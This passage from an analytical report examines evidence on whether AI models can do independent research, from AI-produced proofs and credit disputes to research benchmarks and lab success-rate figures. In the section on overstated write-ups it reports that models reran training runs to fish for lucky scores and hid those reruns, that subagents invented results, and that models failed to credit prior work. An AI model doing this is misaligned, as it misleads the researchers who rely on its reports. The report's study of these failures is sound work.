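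The result is new and correct, and it is worth knowing because it implies two other central conjectures. It would rank at level 3 or above on Google DeepMind's scale, although as recently as March 2026 Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3. People posed the question and decided to give it to the model. If the prompt contained no hints about the method, the model made the main mathematical decisions, including the choice of auxiliary equation, and the proof earns an A.

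Some mathematicians would object that a proof is only part of a contribution. Collas (2026) argues that theorems and proofs are the residue of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. OpenAI partly agrees, describing its manuscripts in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* as "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading an OpenAI proof that solved one of Yuen's own open problems. The main new idea was deep in the paper, with nothing marking its importance, and the Lean version didn't help Yuen understand it.

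These are good reasons to want better explanations, but mathematicians can learn from even a badly explained proof that a conjecture is true. They can then build on the result and stop looking for counterexamples. The proof therefore meets the third condition, and explaining it is further work that a person or a model could do.

The proof that Yuen read starts from one of Yuen's papers and adds new techniques. Building on other people's work is normal in research, but models often fail to credit it. The mathematician Melanie Wood noted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ideas had already appeared in the literature and had not been credited. Wood added that it would be "professional malpractice" for a person who knew of those ideas not to credit them. Howlett reported similar anger in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research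 misconduct, experts say*, after OpenAI released ten more results in August 2026.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship for a fully AI-generated proof would misrepresent how it was produced. That is reasonable, but naming the model as the source doesn't credit the people whose ideas it used. Missing credit also makes a result look newer than it is, so anyone checking novelty has to trace the origins of both the theorem and the ideas in its proof.

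### Whether the model has to choose the question

People who think a researcher must choose the question can point out that choosing a good one is difficult and that the choice itself conveys information. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), they then had a new internal model work on the remaining ones. At a cost of millions of dollars, about 10,000 agents solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

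Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been doing closely related research. The programmer Simon Willison writes that they had worked on it for almost a year, with extensive help from AI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work. Even a rumour of progress helps other researchers, because it suggests a very hard problem may now be within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing. If the approach also came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, they made one of the main decisions.

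Human researchers routinely get credit for answering other people's questions. Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem, and doctoral students often work on a problem their supervisor chose. A famous conjecture reveals little about its proof, since generations of mathematicians have known it without being able to prove it. Google DeepMind's A grade allows people to pose the question for similar reasons. A model that followed only its own interests might even be less useful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* describes the possibility of a separate "AI mathematics" made of discoveries that people already know or don't find interesting.

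At the researcher level, a person may supply the goal, so the model doesn't have to choose the question. But some questions contain much more of the answer than others. A conjecture in mathematics states what to prove and leaves the method open. In experimental work, someone who asks whether removing near-empty shop listings would improve a language model has already had the idea for the filter. An intermediate step from a mathematician's unfinished proof is between these two cases, because a person has already decided how to divide the problem.

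The background supplied with a question also affects how independent the agent's contribution is. In Zimmer and colleagues' method, a researcher may share intuitions and failed strategies, which can keep the agent from pursuing an approach that won't work. A practical test is whether a specialist given exactly the same material would still have to find the main idea.

People contribute less to a result when they give a model many problems at once. In May 2026 a model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not chosen this one in particular. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans for 80 years* (2026), called it the first result produced autonomously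 by an AI that was exciting in itself. When a computer can also check the answers, people don't have to choose which ones to keep.

### An enzyme system and a peer-reviewed paper

Records of human direction matter even more in biology, where a question can contain much of the discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely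 that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If that is true, neither the agents nor the people directing them could have learned of the Copenhagen work through those conversations, so that work doesn't stop the finding from counting as new at the researcher level. The Copenhagen team may still deserve priority, which is a separate question.

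Biologists can check that the enzyme system exists, but in early October nobody knew what it did, so its importance was uncertain. How independently the agents worked is still disputed. If people told the agents which kinds of enzyme or which stretches of DNA to examine, then people made one of the main decisions. Dated copies of the prompts would show whether this happened.

Peer review doesn't settle such questions, as a paper by an AI system shows. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), by Yamada, Lange and colleagues, describes a system that generated complete papers, including the ideas and the experiments. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. That paper reported that a new addition to the training procedure had failed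 to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways.

A negative result can be worth knowing, so the paper may have been a modest contribution. But workshops have a lower acceptance standard than the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers would have met the conference's standard. The paper also credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author. People had chosen the three papers from a larger number of outputs, and reviewers could not have learned this from the manuscript. Reviewers also don't normally rerun experiments. Their scores are therefore some evidence that the work was interesting and weaker evidence that it was correct, but they are no evidence that the system had made the decisions.

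### Important results with limited independence

A model can produce work far more important than the researcher level requires while only partly meeting the condition on independence. People can direct it at the most valuable open problems, so that any success is significant. It can also succeed despite failing often, because it can make thousands of attempts at once and a computer can reject the wrong ones. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results cost between $100 and $1,000.

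Broad knowledge helps as well. In January 2026 OpenAI distinguished three kinds of mathematical discovery: combining known methods, carrying the tools of one field into another, and inventing new kinds of mathematics. It considered only the third beyond models at the time. The first two can yield major results, and a model that knows many fields can contribute to either after a person points out which connection to explore.

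The Navier–Stokes solution shows that a highly significant result may not be a highly independent one. The solution would probably rank at level 4 for significance, since Feng and colleagues give the Poincaré conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, as an example of a level 4 landmark. If the approach turned out to have come from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the theorem would be just as important, but its autonomy grade would fall from A to C. The project would then be weaker evidence for the researcher level than Aletheia's solution of problem 1051, which far fewer mathematicians care about but which Aletheia solved from the published statement alone.

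## Experiments that give models open-ended research

A famous conjecture is a convenient test for a model because mathematicians know what would count as an answer and a computer can check the proof. Most AI research has neither advantage. Testing a model on it requires a question whose answer the model hasn't seen, and a judge who can recognise a good answer that the test's designers did not expect.

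### Finding a question and a judge

A model tested on questions from published papers may have learned the answers in training or may find them online. Three studies avoid this in different ways. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) used an invention too recent for the tested models to have seen, and cut off their internet access. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used questions from two papers that were not yet public. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight problems written for it and kept secret.

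Finding a way to judge the research is harder. With an automatic score, any method that raises the score counts, even an unexpected one. But the score can't distinguish a new method from an old one, and many research questions have no obvious score. Expert readers can assess an unexpected argument, but their verdicts vary. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

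Kirgis and colleagues instead used a method they call shadow evaluation, in which researchers with an unpublished paper grade an agent's attempt at the same question. These researchers had spent months on the question, so they could tell whether the agent had made progress. However, they knew that an AI had written the agent's paper, and they may have preferred their own approach.

The budgets below are partly in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's work by a GPU, the type of chip that trains AI models.

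| Study | Task | Budget | Comparison | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and Bye | Invent a technique for training a language model further | 3,000 GPU-hours for each agent | A recent technique invented by people | Performance scores, then people who read the agent's work |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an unpublished paper's question and write a paper | Six days, $3,000 for running the model, and GPU time for experiments | The standard of a leading conference | The unpublished paper's authors |
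| Jaffe and Sherburn | Get the best score on eight AI research problems | 40 GPU-hours within 120 hours | The best attempt by a human expert | A score on data the model can't see |

### Inventing a training technique

The invention in Owen and Bye's test was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one. Each result is the new technique's gain over the existing one, as a percentage of SDPO's gain. If the existing technique scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new technique that scored 53 would get 30%.

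Sol's technique reached 35% on a generous assessment that ignored how much it slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. In a longer report with the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which is practically no improvement.

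Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. The test was contaminated for these models, but it could still show whether they could implement an idea they already knew. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a method it derived from a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. These failures don't rule out the coder level, though, because the detailed steps and corrections that define that level help much more than a paper does.

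The comparison sets a high bar for the agents because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it was known to have worked. It leaves out researchers who spent similar resources on ideas that failed. The agents clearly fell well short of a successful human project, but a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might have too.

### Answering an unpublished paper's question

Kirgis and colleagues had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 work on each of two research questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data that a model for tabular data receives. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave the personas paper a 2 and the tabular data paper a 1.

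The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft, but never to help with an experiment. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators, as nine of the eleven who answered the question before the runs had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

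The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small sets of synthetic or hand-picked data, got disappointing results and dropped them. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tables agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap".

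A small test can easily miss a good idea, so an agent learns very little from a negative result on a few cases. Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. If an agent tries it on ten cases, it has only about a 15% chance of getting a significant result at the 0.05 cut-off. With a hundred cases, the chance is about 99%.

The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. One reason may be that the reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The set-up also gave the agents no way to decline to write a paper, even when they had nothing to report.

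A NeurIPS paper has to meet a much higher standard than the researcher level, which requires only a small contribution. Kirgis and colleagues did find a few minor results interesting. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly. The personas agent found that this did not happen when it trained a model only on the style of such answers. Kirgis and colleagues describe this result only as potentially interesting, but if it is new and holds up, it could meet the researcher level's four conditions. The two rejections are therefore strong evidence that the agents can't complete a full project, but much weaker evidence about whether they can make a first small contribution.

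### Choosing experiments efficiently

TasteVal isolates one part of research judgement, the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Jaffe and Sherburn call these two roles Researcher and Coder, but the roles are unrelated to the researcher and coder levels. The problems include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts.

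Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, the experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field. They had the same budgets as the models and the same agent to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

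The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach score s / GPU-hours the model needs to reach score s

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so s is the lower of the two final scores. The attempt that ends lower counts as having used all 40 GPU-hours. For example, if the model ends higher and passes the expert's final score after 20 GPU-hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model ends lower and the expert passes the model's final score after 10 GPU-hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

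Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the results, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one problem and a quarter as efficient on another scores 1.

The direct comparison becomes less informative once a model comfortably beats the expert, because further progress no longer counts. Claude Opus 5.0 is therefore the reference for the newest models. If a model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.1 times as efficient as the experts, the model's multiplier would be 2.2.

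By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ greatly between problems. The comparison favours the experts in one way, because a model's score is the average of its six runs and the experts' is the best of about three people. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one problem, but excluding that problem for everyone hardly changed its result.

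Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of the computing used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months. The two rates can differ this much because progress usually slows late in a run, so a slightly higher score can take many more hours of computing to reach. The slower rate is therefore the better guide to how soon models will produce much better results, rather than the same results sooner.

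The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time, and it rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

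TasteVal also makes research easier by providing a clear score, which usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice data from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With so few problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the score during their attempts, so the lower multipliers understate how the models would compare with people who lacked it too.

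### Judging ideas that have no score

Besides time horizons, METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

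METR could decide that a competent design isn't "useful" because it resembles one METR already has or would cost too much to run. People's first designs may often be unusable too, so the result would be easier to interpret if METR also judged designs by people, such as its newest employees. It is still a poor result for the models, because designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research.

METR had already used a set of conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days (METR, 2026). That month, it also assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

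Anthropic tested similar judgement with a benchmark called TASTE. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers compared them in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 comparisons on which researchers tend to agree. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 comparisons, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

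Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences rather than with experimental results. Experts may share a mistaken enthusiasm, and a model that correctly disagreed with them would score lower. TasteVal avoids this because each experiment produces a result. But it can do so only because someone has already chosen the research problem, and choosing it is the part of research judgement that TASTE comes closest to testing.

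Wang and colleagues used short tasks that test several kinds of judgement as well as practical skill. The table shows the success rates of Claude Opus 4.7 in its best harness and the range across all 16 combinations of model and harness.

| Kind of task | Example of what the agent must do | Opus 4.7 | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Tell a real advance from work that merely pleases reviewers | 64.7% | 44.1% to 64.7% |
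| Mindset | Disagree with an instruction, or recognise a dead end | 76.9% | 46.2% to 76.9% |
| Interaction | Use existing tools and work with people | 76.2% | 52.6% to 76.2% |
| Hands-on | Write code, set up experiments and process data | 57.1% | 35.7% to 64.3% |

Opus 4.7 did worst on the hands-on tasks, although the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study succeeded at engineering. The choice of tasks probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues asked contributors to draw on their own difficulties with agents and submit tasks that people find easy but agents often get wrong. The benchmark therefore concentrates on agents' weaknesses and gives a poor estimate of how often they succeed at ordinary engineering. The hands-on and mindset results also come from only 14 and 13 tasks, so one more success would raise either score by seven or eight percentage points.

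Recognising a dead end in a short task designed to contain one is easier than noticing, three days into a project, that the whole approach has failed. This may explain why agents spent days on unpromising papers despite the high mindset score.

### Why the results don't conflict

A model that chooses experiments more efficiently than experts won't necessarily do well at open-ended research, because an agent also has to do several other things. The studies combine these tasks differently.

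Engineering is the strongest of these abilities. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could build and run almost anything they decided to try. The failed attempts to rebuild SDPO suggest a limit, because getting a delicate training method to work takes more than writing code that runs.

Choosing experiments is much easier when each one returns a score, because an agent that makes a poor choice soon finds out. In TasteVal the agent always had a score to improve. The agents writing papers had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing test, and they decided badly. The models differed too. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, whose multiplier in TasteVal was 0.84, so it was probably a little less efficient than the best experts even with a score.

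Invention is different again, and TasteVal hardly requires it. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- Tuned: a known recipe with adjusted settings
- Composed: a new combination of known parts
- Modified: at least one known part with a changed structure
- Invented: at least one part that does not exist in the literature

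None of the submissions was classed as Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including failed and rejected ones. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier of 0.5 or more were classed as Composed. A model can therefore beat the experts by choosing and combining known methods well, which would have earned it little credit in Epoch AI's test.

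None of the experts' submissions were Invented either: 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. The lack of inventions may therefore reflect the budget and the kind of problem as much as the models' ability. The researcher level doesn't require an Invented part, because a Modified one could be a small new contribution if the result is worth knowing. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 submissions from any model was Modified.

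Other experiments had similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models including Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol work on training methods without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the winning methods all resembled published ones.

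The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition model quickly. Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved their results mostly by shortening the training. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's finding, because an idea can be missing from the program an agent starts with but already exist in the literature.

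Models that can prove famous conjectures may still struggle to invent a training method, because bad methods are harder to weed out than wrong proofs. Testing a method takes GPU time, and random variation can make a bad one look like a success.

### Write-ups that overstate the results

Both models in Epoch AI's test exploited that random variation. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Suppose a technique has no effect, and scores vary by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, and an agent that reports only that run will appear to have found an improvement.

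The models' records show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose, but they leave open how deliberate it was.

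Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the existing work behind those mechanisms. Astra did not mention SDPO, even though it had searched for the name in the program it started from. Few of the statements in the write-ups were directly false, but a reader who trusted them would have believed that the techniques were new and effective, so Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

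Kirgis and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents, which are copies that handle part of the work, invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had instructions to check their work and caught the problem each time.

GPT-5.6 Sol also behaved well when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the question about tables in a second experiment. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The same model hid its reruns in Epoch AI's test, so its honesty seems to depend partly on the task. A plausible explanation is that Epoch AI's agents had a number to beat, while a paper could report a failure and still count as finished. TasteVal's agents also had a number to beat, but Jaffe and Sherburn worded the instructions carefully and checked every submission for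 cheating. They found no cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models.

People who use agents for research can copy some of these precautions by accepting negative results, requiring a list of every run, and having someone repeat the best one. These steps would catch inflated scores, but a reader would still need to know the literature to notice an old idea under a new name.

### Small budgets and weak harnesses

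A common objection to such experiments is that the models could have done better with more money, more time or better software. Models and people did not have equal budgets. In TasteVal, an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123. For the cost of one expert attempt, a team could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the attempt with the best practice score.

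More thinking probably also helps. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53% more. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. In these runs, the model often predicted each result numerically beforehand and listed reasons for stopping an experiment early, as a careful researcher might.

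The objection is less convincing for the two rejected papers. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The original researchers spent much longer and used far more GPU time, but an agent that stops early would not benefit from a larger allowance. The experts also complained mainly about the choice of data and the reasoning, not the amount of work.

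The harness, OpenClaw, had a bug that made the agents lose track of what they had been doing. This happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other, yet both papers failed in similar ways. For the second experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol worked in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and again ran tests that were too small and contributed nothing new. This time the budget ran out after little more than two days. Sol had spent most of it trying different hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left to write the paper. A larger budget might have helped here, as might a harness that set money aside for each stage.

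In TasteVal, the model choosing the experiments never saw the code, which could also have held it back. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 do everything itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the second agent, although the margin of error is too wide to rule out a moderate difference.

Fable 5's score of 2% in Epoch AI's test calls for extra caution because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues did not test it on their questions for that reason. The same limits may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test, so the 2% may understate what the underlying model can do, but they can't explain Sol's 15%.

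## Records of agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies can see how agents handle the research that people actually give them, which outside experiments can't show. Their staff use agents throughout the day, sometimes with unreleased models, and logs record each request and its result. These logs cover far more work than the two questions in Kirgis and colleagues' study or the eight problems in TasteVal. But they include only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and outsiders see only the figures that the companies choose to publish.

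### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person "a few days".

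| Phrase | How it fits the three levels |
|---|---|
| "can carry out" | Every level requires this, but the phrase sets no success rate. |
| "well-defined" | This suggests the assistant level, although a task can be well defined and still unfamiliar. |
| "research tasks" | These are parts of a project, so the system need not manage a whole one. |
| "under human direction" | Direction could be a one-line request, as at the assistant level, or a detailed plan with corrections, as at the coder level. |
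| "a few days" | This describes the length of a task, not its novelty. |

The definition most naturally describes the assistant level, perhaps with some coder-level work. Strictly, it doesn't guarantee even the assistant level, because an agent that needed step-by-step help with conventional work would also fit. It certainly doesn't require the researcher level, since a person may make all the main decisions.

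OpenAI had earlier described the goal a little differently. In March, Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the company was aiming for an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks of a few days. "Autonomous" suggests less help than "under human direction", though someone still has to assign an autonomous intern its tasks.

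OpenAI gave no pass mark for the goal, and much of its evidence was about how heavily researchers use agents. The evidence closest to the definition is how often agents succeed at delegated tasks. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one intervention. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, and an agent may finish much sooner. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, incorrectly describes these as tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

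Frequent interventions are compatible with "human direction", so these results fit most of the definition. They are much weaker evidence about tasks that take a few days, because four to eight hours is at most one working day and longer tasks are usually harder. OpenAI also acknowledged that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The goal for 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI follow human intentions. Heaven reports that the system will consist of many agents, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center". This would be far more than the single small contribution the researcher level requires.

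### How OpenAI scores delegated tasks

OpenAI uses an AI agent to examine the record of a work session and try to classify the task as a success or failure. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and also records whether anyone intervened. It left every session with an uncertain outcome out of its September figures.

Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier examines 100 sessions and finds a clear outcome in 60, of which 36 are successes. The reported rate is 36/60, or 60%. The true rate could be anywhere from 36%, if all 40 uncertain sessions were failures, to 76%, if all were successes.

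Sessions without a clear outcome are unlikely to be a random sample. People can quickly check whether a repaired program runs, but they may not know for months whether an agent interpreted an experiment correctly. A success rate based only on clear outcomes therefore probably reflects engineering more than research judgement.

Some failures look like successes when the session ends. Schwartz needed hours to find the wrong formula in Claude's physics paper, and a classifier applied only to the session before he found it might have detected a finished calculation and no complaints. Similarly, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

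A count of interventions also leaves out any guidance in the opening request, so OpenAI would have to score that request too before placing an agent at a level.

### The November figures

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November with an updated method. Its September successes had included tasks where a person stepped in, but the new rates count only tasks that agents completed without intervention, so the new figures can't extend September's series. The new figures for March and October can be compared with each other, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that comparison.

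| Estimated human time | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Classifier errors would distort the lower success rates most. Suppose the classifier mislabels one in ten successful sessions and one in ten failed ones. A true success rate p would then appear as 0.1 + 0.8p. The 13% for March would correspond to a true rate of about 4%, and the 35% for October to about 31%, so the real improvement would be larger than the reported one.

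METR's logistic curve can be used to estimate a time horizon from these rates. If typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the bands' geometric midpoints, the curve crosses 50% at about 50 minutes for March's rates and about 2.2 hours for October's. By this estimate, the horizon doubled about every five months. The figures are approximate because two points are too few to test the shape of the curve, and March's crossing lies outside the range of the data.

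The 2.2-hour horizon from OpenAI's estimates is far shorter than the working week estimated from METR's tests for recent models. The gap may come more from whom the agents are compared with than from what the agents can do. METR times people who are new to a project, and on its own software they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows its systems, 2.2 hours would correspond to between 11 and 40 hours for a newcomer.

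Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a trained model and delivering its answers to users). The practitioners interviewed in 2024 had expected both coding and monitoring to be relatively easy to automate.

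A monitoring agent mostly looks for known warning signs, while serving code has to be correct and fast on large systems. If the serving tasks were also longer, their length would explain part of the difference in success rates. Either way, a team that delegates both kinds of work because "agents succeed about half the time" will check the monitoring too much and the serving code too little.

### How the choice of tasks affects success rates

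People tend to delegate the tasks they expect an agent to complete, so the success rate depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the agent. OpenAI gave the same warning about its November figures, because researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned between March and October.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the two-to-four-hour band contains easier and harder tasks.

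| | Share of easier tasks | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 26% | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| October, same agent with easier tasks | 72% | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| October, better agent with harder tasks | 12% | 90% | 40% | 46% |

In both versions of October, overall success doubles, as it did in OpenAI's data. In one, the agent hasn't improved. In the other, it has improved by 30 percentage points on each kind of task, but the overall rate rises by less because the mix of tasks is harder.

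OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks. If the tasks within each band also became harder, the November figures understate the agents' progress. But researchers who use agents every day also learn which requests work, and that would raise the rates. The experiments on fixed tasks make it very likely that agents had improved since March, but they can't show how much of OpenAI's increase came from better agents.

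Heavy users may also affect the rates. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, while researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If every session counts equally, a minority of researchers could account for most of the sessions, and they may be unusually good at choosing and describing tasks.

The success rate covers only the tasks that people delegate. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. If researchers delegated 40% of their work and agents completed 46% of that unaided, agents would have done about 18% of all the work without intervention.

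Anthropic has tried to measure its work as a whole. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI research and development is done by AI. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the proposal distinguishes work where AI "collaborates" with people from work where it "leads". The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude supplies some of the ratings.

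"Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which resembles a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. In one case, Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. That is assistant-level work if the methods are standard, and the 26% could consist mostly of such tasks.

To remove the effect of researchers choosing which tasks to delegate, a company could have them list their tasks before deciding who will do them, then give a random half to agents. It could also give every new model the same task, which Anthropic already does in one of its tests.

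### Anthropic's three kinds of work

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared Claude's progress to the career of an employee who first carries out tasks that others specify, then designs ways to reach goals, and eventually chooses which problems to work on.

| Kind of work | Anthropic's example | Comparison with the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a specified task | Fix an export button that doesn't work | Assistant level, if the method is established |
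| Design an approach to a goal | Find out why a network slows down under heavy load | Assistant level for a conventional problem. Researcher level if the work leads to a new and correct result that is worth knowing. |
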